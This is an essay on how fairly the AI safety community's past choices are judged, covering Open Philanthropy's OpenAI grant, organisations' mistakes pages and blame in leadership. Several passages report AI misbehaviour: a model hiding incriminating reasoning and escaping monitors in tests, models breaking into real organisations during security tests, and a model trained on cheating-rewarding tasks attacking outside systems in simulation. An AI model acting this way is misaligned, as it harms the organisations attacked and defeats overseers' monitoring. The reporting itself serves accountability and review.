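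In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He concluded that specifying what people value, one part of the alignment problem, was easier than MIRI had suggested. Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was making it care. But he admitted that nobody had predicted GPT-4. A colleague conceded that neither of them had expected such fluent language before AI could match people at general science.

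Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 cares about human values, so the two positions are compatible. The two sides disagreed mostly about what MIRI had meant years earlier, which is easy to misremember once the outcome is known. One participant on MIRI's side recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. The prediction was correct, but another reader noted that it came after GPT-3 had shown much of what language models could do.

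Some people in the community did better. By 2018 Christiano and Geoffrey Irving both thought language models were the most important place to study alignment, and Irving built a team at OpenAI to do that. They chose the right technology before it was impressive, which gives them a stronger claim to foresight than general optimism would.

The AI safety community did little to make models understand language. Christiano points out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had no connection to alignment. Companies wanted systems that understood customers, so they would have built them without the community's help. Feedback training deserves some credit for turning that understanding into obedience, but most of this success was luck. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told 80,000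 Hours in 2023 that recent developments were favourable to alignment because language models know so much about people.

The luck has lasted for some time. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports that simple changes to training are very effective at improving models' behavior. Anthropic tests this by having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third grades the result, and its successive models improved markedly during 2025. He describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Both assessments come from inside a company that sells such models, though both also warn that the harder problem remains.

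This luck also affects how people judge older plans. Teaching AI through human judgment now seems wise, and MIRI's search for an entirely different foundation seems misguided, partly because of how language models turned out.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Overseers can read this chain of thought for signs that a model intends to cheat or cause harm. Few early safety plans counted on anything like it. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project was one attempt to use progress in language models for alignment, but language models already existed by then.

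Companies had their own reason to build readable reasoning, since models solve hard problems better when they work through the steps. The community mostly contributed by noticing that this was useful for oversight and arguing for keeping it. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

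It has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and escaped the monitors in some tests. OpenAI adds that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall.

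Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead an industry standard.

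Companies adopted readable reasoning because it was useful to them, and they may drop it if they find something more efficient. The AI safety community can therefore earn more credit for preserving readable reasoning than for its adoption. Suppose an agreed standard raised the chance that leading models' reasoning stays readable for five years from 30% to 50%. Whoever secured the standard would deserve credit for that 20-point increase, even if the companies later broke the agreement.

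### Lists of achievements

Shortly after the OpenAI board failed to remove Sam Altman, Scott Alexander published a defence of effective altruism. He complained that people were judging the movement by that episode and the FTX collapse alone. He credited it with saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and improving conditions for hundreds of millions of farm animals. On AI, he credited it with feedback training, laying the foundations of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks), making AI safety a recognised field, and helping to found Anthropic. He called its mistakes comparatively minor.

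Alexander fairly complained that judging a movement by its two worst weeks gives too much weight to dramatic outcomes, and a fuller record corrects that. But a list of good outcomes has the same weakness if nobody estimates what would have happened without the movement. One reader objected that Alexander had left out the movement's part in getting OpenAI started, which many people in AI safety consider a serious mistake. The reader also pointed out that many of the same donors would still have given to good causes without effective altruism.

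The omission matters because Christiano's team developed feedback training largely at OpenAI. If the movement takes credit for the method, it also has to count the effects of its support for OpenAI, discounting both for what others would have done anyway. Those effects might be small, since Open Philanthropy's grant probably sped OpenAI up by no more than a few months.

Other readers disputed what counts as an achievement. One classed eight of the AI entries as gains in power or influence, such as seats on OpenAI's board, while a defender counted only three. Alexander also listed OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its resources to controlling future superintelligence, but OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Persuading the company to make that promise may have been a good use of effort, but a promise is an early step towards safety, and a reviewer should credit it only with the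 value that could have been expected at the time.

A tiny effect on the risk of human extinction, in either direction, could also outweigh everything the movement has done about malaria. One critic calculated that saving 200,000 lives is equivalent to reducing that risk by about 0.0025 percentage points, counting only people alive today (200,000 ÷ 8 billion). A defender replied that Alexander was addressing readers who don't think in those terms. That is a good reason to write the list as he did, but the list still gives no estimate of how large the effects of the AI entries were, or even whether they were good or bad.

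### Being right about AI and choosing well

Dylan Matthews, the journalist who dismissed the danger from AI after attending a conference in 2015, now thinks he was obviously wrong and has made the most generous case for the community's judgment. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who went on to found much of interpretability research and co-found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. They bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important when most experts and institutions showed little interest in it.

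Matthews had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream scientists and financial institutions would have been preparing for it. He no longer trusts that inference, and he now gives much more weight to the AI safety community's forecasts. He has good recent evidence for doing so. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that proved very accurate, although they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

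The conference is weaker evidence. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he met there, and the people he names later became prominent. Attendees whose bets failed are easier to forget. A fair test would score the predictions of everyone who spoke about AI in 2015. Matthews also works for Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of the community, though he discloses this.

A sceptical reader accepted that the community had been right about the course of AI but doubted that its efforts had made much difference. The reader argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made people afraid of AI, and that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway because customers don't want a black box.

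If customer demand were the main reason companies do interpretability research, companies with similar customers should do similar amounts of it. Another participant counted citations to recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with other companies far behind. This roughly matched an outside rating of how seriously each company took safety. The count came from a quick search, and the participant expected disagreement over the details. Still, the pattern suggests that people who cared about safety made the field grow earlier or faster than the market would have, though it doesn't show how much safer anyone is as a result.

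Supporters also listed better-staffed government AI institutes, independent testing organisations and programmes that train new researchers. Another reader pointed out that these are all intermediate steps, whereas the sceptic had asked about final results. One supporter answered that AI has not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. This is a fair reason to postpone judging the results, but it also means supporters can't claim final success yet.

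A person can be right about a risk and still respond to it badly. A town engineer may correctly predict a flood and then build the wall on the wrong side of the river. Her forecast deserves praise and is a reason to take her next warning seriously, but it is not a reason to build walls where she did.

Open Philanthropy, MIRI and Anthropic's founders all believed that AI might transform the world and could be very dangerous, yet they chose very different plans. The growth of AI since then has vindicated that belief, but it can't show which of them acted well on it.

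## Which decisions get reviewed and how organisations describe their own mistakes

Dylan Matthews remembers the people from the 2015 conference who later became prominent, and the AI safety community's choices are likewise debated only if they became prominent. The OpenAI grant, the FTX money, the founding of Anthropic and the dismissal of Sam Altman were all large and public. Critics can link each to a few people, and most came before an event that dominated the news. MIRI's turn to secrecy is a partial exception, since the bad news was reported in a few sentences of a strategy update.

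A reviewer who judges every one of these cases correctly can still get the wrong picture of the people involved if failures are reviewed more often than successes. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants and 10 end in public disaster. If commentators look closely at 8 of the disasters and 4 of the other 190 grants, disasters make up two-thirds of the grants they discuss but only 5% of all the funder's grants. In the earlier example of 1,000 decision-makers, 30% were careless, but among the 460 who failed, 180 (39%) were. Someone who studied only the failures would overstate how careless the field was, even without outcome bias.

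### Decisions that leave no trace

The outcome of a refused grant is rarely visible. The applicant may have found the money elsewhere, or given up and taken another job. An option that was never pursued leaves even less evidence. In its published case for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy mentioned a third laboratory, Vicarious, that might have met its criteria for a partner. It did not know enough to be confident, because Vicarious published much less about its research than OpenAI or DeepMind did. Hardly anyone now asks whether Open Philanthropy should have found out more.

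When an organisation starts something too late, the mistake has no specific date. MIRI was ranking policy ahead of research by 2024. If it should have done so in 2018, the six-year delay may have done more harm than its secrecy did, but there was no news story about the delay.

Failures that cause no visible harm get little attention even when someone discloses them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, and most of the coverage led on its higher estimate of the danger from misaligned models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious item was that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered contractors' conversations. If one of those conversations had led to an attack, the same lapse would probably have become the best-known AI safety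 failure in the world.

### Harm from doing nothing

People also judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and put the difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, so the true difference may be smaller. The difference was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

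Experiments with real money had similar results. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no such effect in participants' own choices, but it summarises several earlier studies of punishment. Most used variants of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Players were punished more for taking money directly from the other person than for having an intermediary take it, even though the intermediary had no choice. In a related game, recipients punished a selfish split less often if it was already the status quo. More players also let a selfish default stand instead of acting when a third party could punish them. People may therefore have chosen some of the omissions missing from the record because they expected less blame for them.

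Suppose a funder turns down a project that costs 4 units and has a 10% chance of producing 100. The refusal loses 6 units of expected value (0.1 × 100 − 4). Funding a project with an expected value of −6 loses the same amount, but only the funded project can fail publicly. Baron and Hershey's participants rated people lower for refusing a gamble that would have won, but when a grant is refused, usually nobody learns what the project would have produced.

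It is reasonable to treat omissions more leniently when other funders could have stepped in, but the same reasoning applies to acts. One funder makes a grant, whereas every funder in the world failed to pay for a project that never happened, and any of them could still have done so. This argument depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a funder also did less damage if others would have made its harmful grant anyway.

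People who make decisions seem to share the asymmetry. *Charting meta-analytic evidence for the action-effect* (Chambers, 2022) describes research in which people regret a harmful action more than an inaction with the same result, so lists of regrets are likely to contain too few omissions. Holden Karnofsky's regret about FTX is an exception, though it took the company's collapse to bring the omission to light. A week after the bankruptcy, *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* (Karnofsky, 2022) explained why he would wait before reflecting in public. The following March, he wrote that he had had some concerns about Sam Bankman-Fried but had thought of the situation as not his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with Bankman-Fried or FTX. He wished he had asked whether Bankman-Fried's growing association with effective altruism was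 a bad thing, and whether to distance the movement from him.

### A fairer sample

The remedy is to choose the decisions before looking at how they turned out. Open Philanthropy's public grants database makes this possible because its entries list the recipient, amount, award date and focus area. A reviewer could assess Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2015 to 2019 as follows.

1. List every grant in those years under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the database's name for the field.
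2. Put the very largest grants into the sample automatically and draw the rest at random. Hoffman wrote in 2017 that the OpenAI grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so a draw weighted by dollars at that time would have picked it more than half the time. A draw that ignored size would probably have missed it.
3. Have one person collect the documents dated before each award, and another grade the decision without learning the result. Nobody can do this for OpenAI, but it should work for most of the others.
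4. Ask Open Philanthropy what it turned down in the same months, and draw from that list too.

| Decision | Amount | How it gets into the sample | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Automatically, because of its size | A grant for safety research only, more inquiry into Vicarious, or no grant |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | By random draw, in this example | A smaller renewal, a single year, or the same money for other groups |
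| A refused application | Known only to the funder | By random draw from the private list | Paying for all or part of it |

Suppose the draw selects the MIRI grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), the grant renewed and enlarged an earlier one of $500,000, and its investigator was Nick Beckstead, who later ran the FTX Future Fund. The grader would see MIRI's published mathematics and whatever MIRI had told Open Philanthropy about the research directions it began that year, but not MIRI's decision thirteen months later to stop publishing most results or its admission of failure in December 2020.

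After grading the decision, the reviewer would look at the outcome. The failure should change the grade very little, because research often fails. But the file would lead the reviewer to ask whether a three-year commitment gave Open Philanthropy any right to read the work it was paying for, which the arguments over OpenAI and FTX would never prompt. For almost two of those years, most of the new results were secret. Even without foreseeing the secrecy policy, a funder could have asked for confidential access in October 2017 because three years is a long time.

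If 10% of a funder's grants were poor decisions, a random sample of ten would include at least one only 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and raising that to 90% would take a sample of 22. Finding no poor decisions among ten grants is therefore weak evidence that the funder chooses well. If a reviewer found 2 poor decisions in a sample of 20, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%.

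Many entries in Open Philanthropy's database are only one sentence long, such as one recording $400,000 over two years for the Effective Institutions Project's work related to AI governance. A reviewer would need the internal memo to judge a grant like that. No list of refusals can include projects that people never proposed because they assumed they would be refused.

### The review that nobody could find

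Until someone draws such a sample, most of the evidence about ordinary decisions comes from the organisations themselves. An organisation that admits a mistake can attribute it to bad luck, poor execution or poor judgment. If it was unlucky, it should make the same choice again. If it executed the decision poorly, it should make the same choice but prepare better, and if its judgment was poor, it should choose differently. A useful account also includes the original reasoning, so that outsiders can check which explanation is right.

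Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review of its three-year OpenAI grant when the term ended in 2020 and it would consider renewal. Besides the follow-up questions it had set for the partnership, it meant to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. In July 2022, Magnuson reported in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?* that he had searched Open Philanthropy's website and the Effective Altruism Forum and had not found the review. Open Philanthropy had not promised to publish it, and may not have written one if it never considered renewing the grant.

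Magnuson saw no further grants to OpenAI in the database and inferred, while calling it speculation, that Open Philanthropy had not found OpenAI to be a positive force. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had set up a for-profit company in 2019, which gave it much better sources of money. His explanation makes the inference very weak. If Open Philanthropy would have stopped funding OpenAI 95% of the time after an unfavourable review and 85% of the time after a favourable one, it was only about 1.1 times as likely to stop after an unfavourable review (a likelihood ratio of 1.1).

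A review from early 2020 would be unusually valuable now because it would predate GPT-3, ChatGPT and the attempt to remove Altman. Its writers could have assessed what three years on the board had achieved without knowing about those events, which nobody can do today.

The nearest public substitute is Karnofsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and thought it had set some important precedents. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to involve Open Philanthropy in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, where he does not look back on the grant "as one of the better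 grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". The second half suggests he meant it was one of the better ones, though one forum reader took him to be very uncertain.

Karnofsky rightly judged the grant by its purpose, but he gave no example of a decision that the board seat had changed. When he discussed things that had gone wrong, he appealed to luck without naming a particular mistake, saying that some unintended consequences are unavoidable in philanthropy. He was also defending his own grant and years on the board, so his remarks are weaker evidence than a review by someone else would be.

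MIRI's admission of failure is easier to check against its original reasoning, which MIRI had published two years earlier. But most of the research is still private, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the team carried it out badly.

### Mistakes pages

Some charities keep a public list of their errors. The practice goes back at least to GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* covers its reviews from 2012 onwards and warns that it is not exhaustive.

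Several entries in 80,000 Hours' account of its own mistakes separate bad outcomes from decisions that were bad given what was known at the time, a distinction that arguments about AI strategy tend to miss. In July 2018, hackers obtained some users' data from Typeform, which hosted the charity's web forms. Staff had flagged the risk a year earlier, looked at other services and decided that switching was not worthwhile. The charity does not think this was a mistake *ex ante*, though it accepts that others might disagree. In April 2019, a staff member removed the newsletter sign-up from the homepage, expecting to lose only subscribers who rarely read it. Sign-ups fell by about 40% for eight months, and the lost subscribers turned out to be as engaged as the rest. 80,000 Hours calls this an *ex ante* mistake because the staff member could have analysed the data first.

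In its entry on FTX, 80,000 Hours says that it deeply regrets having held up Bankman-Fried as a positive example and that it has since changed how it vets such stories. But the entry does not describe what staff did to vet him before featuring him, or whether they had heard about the 2018 walkout at Alameda. Without that information, readers can't tell whether featuring him was careless or merely unlucky.

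80,000 Hours needed outside help to find the most important mistake on its list for 2019. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy contacted people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had claimed as successes and asked what they would have done without its advice. She estimated that the organisation had overstated its effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two. Its own assessment had failed on how much credit it deserved for those changes, where an organisation has the strongest motive to be generous to itself.

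The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, contains more embarrassing admissions, which are credible because they make CEA look bad. In 2016, CEA sent dishonest emails, some with fake deadlines, to fill a conference. When it reported on EA Funds, its donation service, it lowered its standard for success after the fact. More than once it publicly promised to assess its EA Grants programme and did not. It also never delivered a promised "detailed review" of a 2016 fellowship that had made some applicants deeply uncomfortable, and it now thinks too much time has passed for the review to be worthwhile. CEA mostly blames poor execution, particularly running too many projects with too few staff.

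CEA also lists the kinds of mistake it leaves out, including problems that affected only its own staff. Most entries on its mistakes page have a paragraph on how CEA fell short, but the FTX entry describes no mistake by CEA and cites the Mintz investigation instead. The entry also omits the 2018 complaints about Alameda that reportedly reached CEA's trustees.

### The laboratories' accounts of 2026

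In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its later and longer explanation, blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. A company-wide security drive had begun in April and redirected about 150 engineers, but Anthropic concedes that "What this work missed was evaluations". It does not explain why, so readers can't judge whether leaving evaluations out was a reasonable choice of priorities.

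Anthropic also suspects that its checks on training tasks prevented worse incidents. It tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that rewarded or could reward cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly. This is better evidence than most organisations can offer about what would otherwise have happened, though it comes from simulations that Anthropic designed.

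Anthropic later withdrew part of its first account of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were inside a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements, and regards the models' reasoning as biased. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

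In one of the four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after it identified the target systems as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of the incident, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the good ending may have been lucky. Nobody can rerun a board meeting or a grant decision, but the result is a reason not to give anyone credit for a single near miss.

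Outsiders prompted much of what Anthropic found. Anthropic started looking after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The letter put the gap between the earliest known incident and its discovery at about three months, but the January case, which came to light in August, makes it about seven. Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that OpenAI had already published a METR review of its own incident when Anthropic was still planning one. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and lets employees share confidential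 information.

| Account | Explanation given | Original reasoning | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on the OpenAI grant | None needed, since he defends it | Partly | What the board seat changed |
| MIRI on its research, 2020 | The approach did not work | Yes, published in 2018 | The research itself |
| 80,000 Hours on its newsletter | Judgment | Yes | Little |
| 80,000 Hours on FTX | Misplaced trust | No | What staff checked beforehand |
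| Centre for Effective Altruism on its promised reviews | Execution | Briefly | The reviews |
| Centre for Effective Altruism on FTX | None | No | The 2018 complaints |
| Anthropic on the break-ins | Execution, and faults in the models | Partly | Why the security drive missed evaluations |

### Reasons for silence

Many of these gaps have innocent explanations. Former directors usually have to keep a company's secrets. Organisations facing lawsuits or claims from a bankruptcy estate could lose money by speculating about their own faults, and people who complained in confidence may not want their complaints published. Publishing too much can also be a mistake, and an old version of GiveWell's mistakes page lists "Errors in publishing private material" from 2009 to 2012. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation with a similar page, says it leaves out a small number of errors to protect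 privacy.

After FTX failed, Karnofsky gave several reasons for waiting before he commented publicly. He said that his quick reactions tend to be emotional and to overcorrect, and that he expected to be more honest when he was not rushing. He also thought some readers wanted a juicy story or wanted to harm effective altruism, and he was busy with people whose funding had vanished. These are good reasons, and his later reflections are franker than most official statements. He admitted, for example, that he had been growing less cautious before the collapse, partly because people associated with FTX seemed to be succeeding with less caution.

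Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who wait months to write down what they believed will remember it as closer to what happened than it was. A decision-maker can avoid this by writing a private, dated account within days and publishing it once the legal danger has passed.

Silence can also protect people who don't deserve it. In a comment on Karnofsky's November 2022 post, Wei Dai listed parallels between FTX and OpenAI. One was that concerns stayed private, partly because of non-disparagement agreements, which bar former employees from criticising a company. OpenAI's exit agreements became a public scandal eighteen months later.

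A legal reason for silence usually covers only some of the facts. Karnofsky may never be free to describe OpenAI's board meetings. But if Open Philanthropy estimated before the grant how likely the money was to speed up AI, it could probably publish that estimate without revealing any of OpenAI's secrets. If it made no estimate, saying so would also be informative.

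## What fear of blame does to present decisions

Organisations also have a reason not to admit mistakes, because their leaders may lose their positions if they do. In the 2024 LessWrong argument that began with Fowler's post in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, for example, one participant wanted everyone who had encouraged people to work with AI companies to retire, willingly or not. The participant wrote that there was no need to blame them, because they had had their reasons, but that they "chose wrong and should not continue to be leaders".

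### Should the people who chose wrongly step down?

Another participant laid out the case for removing leaders. Many effective altruists had trusted that their leaders had good reasons, which they couldn't share, for supporting companies that might endanger everyone. Some had followed their leaders' advice and worked for years in jobs that made AI more capable. On this view, if the strategy was obviously doomed, choosing it is evidence that the leaders have poor judgment, and they should lose respect and power for that reason.

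When Fowler complained that decision-makers have nothing at stake, a sceptic replied that many of these leaders believed AI could kill them, so they already had as much at stake as anyone can. The sceptic also doubted that the thought of exclusion seven years later would have deterred anybody in 2017. Ben Pace replied that people worry all the time about how a decision will affect their reputation in their field.

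Opponents asked whether everyone whose decision turns out badly should have to retire, which they thought would discourage bets that are worth making but will probably fail. Even an unselfish leader could turn down such a bet. Suppose it is worth 5 units on average and has an 80% chance of failing, and the leader believes that any successor would do 10 units less good. If failure means removal, the bet is worth 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −3, so the leader turns it down. The leader's belief about the successor is the weak point in this reasoning, since most leaders probably think they would be hard to replace.

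The defender of removal said that the aim was to learn from past decisions without discouraging good bets. Joe Collman, another participant, doubted that this was possible, because omissions mostly go unnoticed. A leader who wants to look wise should therefore make safe bets and pass up risky, valuable ones. Collman admitted that he was not fully informed about Open Philanthropy, but he thought it was already making too few unclear bets.

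A run of failures can reveal little about a grantmaker's skill, as some invented figures show. A good grantmaker backs projects that each have a 10% chance of great success, and a poor one backs projects with a 5% chance each. The good one has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of no great success in ten grants. The last column shows how confident a reviewer who started out 70% sure that the grantmaker was good would be after seeing the results.

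| Grants made, none a great success | Chance of this for a good grantmaker | Chance for a poor one | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the grantmaker is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 69% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 1.7 | 58% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 5.1 | 32% |

A funder that dismissed everyone with no success in ten grants would lose more good grantmakers than poor ones. Those who stayed would also learn to choose safe grants. Ten risky grants, each with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of value, are worth 100 units on average. Ten safe grants, each with a 90% chance of producing 3 units, are worth 27. A grantmaker who chose the safe grants would almost certainly keep the job, but the funder would lose nearly three-quarters of the expected value.

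These figures cover projects that merely fail, and Collman accepted that harmful ones are different. He distinguished wasting money in ways that are hard to justify from funding something that was clearly likely to do great harm. He thought the best policies would involve a good deal of such waste, so anyone who wanted to punish grantmakers for funding harmful projects should say explicitly that they would not be punished for waste. This is the best compromise in the thread, but it does not settle whether anyone should step down over the 2017 grant. That depends on how clear the likely harm was in March 2017, and the defender of removal claimed only that the strategy was obviously doomed "in retrospect".

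Another participant proposed judging leaders by how they treated opponents. A leader who says a decision is close and that others might reasonably disagree can be wrong and keep their position, but one who uses influence to belittle or silence critics should not get the same allowance. A reviewer can apply this standard without knowing how the decision turned out. Wei Dai offered a possible test case from 2022, when someone raised OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky answered that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. Dai thought he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI. That is a fair criticism of Karnofsky's lack of curiosity, but it doesn't show that he suppressed anyone.

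### Reviews without blame

Ebenezer Dukakis thought the people calling for removal were looking for a scapegoat. He argued that if the grant was a big mistake, it needed a detailed investigation, which would go best with the cooperation of those involved. He quoted a Google engineering handbook on "blameless postmortems", written reviews of what went wrong that assume everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Reviewers look for weaknesses in the system, such as a missing check, instead of blaming individuals, because people who fear punishment hide problems. The handbook traces the practice to healthcare and aviation. Dukakis added that everyone in AI may make serious mistakes, in which case replacing leaders after each one would leave the field permanently run by beginners.

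His main opponent asked who Karnofsky and Paul Christiano were accountable to. A blameless review makes sense when the head of an organisation investigates its own staff, because the head can demand their records and change how they work. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. A Google engineer answers to managers, but Open Philanthropy's executives answer mainly to the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and hardly at all to the researchers who followed their lead. If those researchers promise not to blame anyone, they give up their only means of pressure and may get no review in return.

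Dukakis agreed that this changed things, and said he would have been more sympathetic to a demand for an investigation or an apology. His opponent conceded in turn that nobody on LessWrong could remove the leaders anyway, because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field. Both concessions support a review of causes rather than culprits, which Moskovitz and Tuna could commission and require their staff to cooperate with. They could also commit in advance to publishing what confidentiality allows, since the critic's objection stands without that commitment.

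### Research on defensive decisions

Someone makes a defensive decision when they pass over the option they think is best for the organisation and pick one that protects them from blame. A typical example is a manager who has already chosen a plan but hires consultants to have someone to blame if it fails.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. Managers whose teams discussed failures openly reported fewer defensive decisions than those whose teams looked for a culprit. The correlation was −0.31, so a team's attitude to failure accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

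The survey can't show that blame caused the defensive decisions. The same managers rated their teams and themselves, so unhappy ones may have given gloomy answers to both questions. Senior managers passed the invitation down level by level, and Artinger and colleagues suspect that some with more to hide did not forward it, in which case the true figures would be higher.

The managers' own examples suggest that fear of blame is only part of the problem. More than a third concerned avoiding a conflict. One manager expected a senior colleague to do serious damage but kept them on rather than confront them. Over the next 16 months, some services stalled and people began looking for other jobs. Another 19% of the examples involved giving in to superiors.

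A defensive choice can be a risky one. Artinger and colleagues give the example of fund managers before the 2008 financial crisis who thought assets were overpriced but bought them because everyone else was buying. A grantmaker could similarly back a fashionable AI company because agreeing with respected colleagues wouldn't put their job at risk.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about causes, from an experiment that gave 315 managers written scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when they imagined a workplace where it was unsafe to admit mistakes and the boss was not open and genuine. An open boss made up for an unsafe workplace. In what they call a first estimate, the researchers put the organisation's missed opportunities at 10.8% of its annual revenue. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*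 (2025) objects that the hypotheses seem to concern correlation, so the causal language may be too strong. Answering a questionnaire also puts no manager's job at risk, so their real choices could differ in either direction.

### Judging the process or the result

Artinger and colleagues advise organisations to reward a good process, because managers can't control results. But the best-designed test of the question supports judging people by their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for a ten-month tournament. One group had to answer for how they reached their forecasts, another for how accurate the forecasts were, and a third for both, while the fourth was a control group. Answering for results had long-term benefits when conditions were uncertain and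 changing, although earlier research had suggested that it harms judgment.

The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different numbers of decisions. A forecasting tournament has many questions that are answered within months, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. A funder makes a few large grants whose results take years, which puts it near the top of the table of grantmakers. It should therefore judge each grant by the process behind it, and judge staff by the accuracy of the many small forecasts they make while the grants are under way.

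Judging only the process is also risky, because staff who answer only for following a procedure have a reason to stick to it even when a strange proposal deserves an exception. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) compared how process and outcome accountability affect two errors: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

Critics can also push an organisation from one error to the opposite one. They blame American intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". They argue that it rewards symbolic changes over real reform, and that rival critics should agree beforehand on how to measure accuracy. Scott Alexander's opposite lessons from FTX and the OpenAI board are a similar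 case, and neither set of lessons included a measure that both groups of critics had accepted in advance.

### Has blame changed AI safety since 2022?

The evidence that fear of blame affects present decisions is mostly anecdotal. The most specific claim comes from Oliver Habryka, who, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, argues that since about mid-2023 Open Philanthropy's grants have had to be *obviously* low in risk to its reputation, whereas low risk used to be enough. He attributes the change to the donors' concerns and to poor communication between them and Open Philanthropy's staff. Staff who are unsure what a donor will accept would decide defensively, avoiding anything they might have to justify.

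Habryka's account is one person's, and he has an interest in the question because LessWrong depends on donations. Open Philanthropy replied in writing but declined to join a recorded discussion. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy employee, complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what its global catastrophic risks team does and doesn't fund. Outsiders might judge Open Philanthropy differently without those misconceptions. A reviewer could settle much of this by comparing Open Philanthropy's internal reasons for refusing grants in 2021 and 2024.

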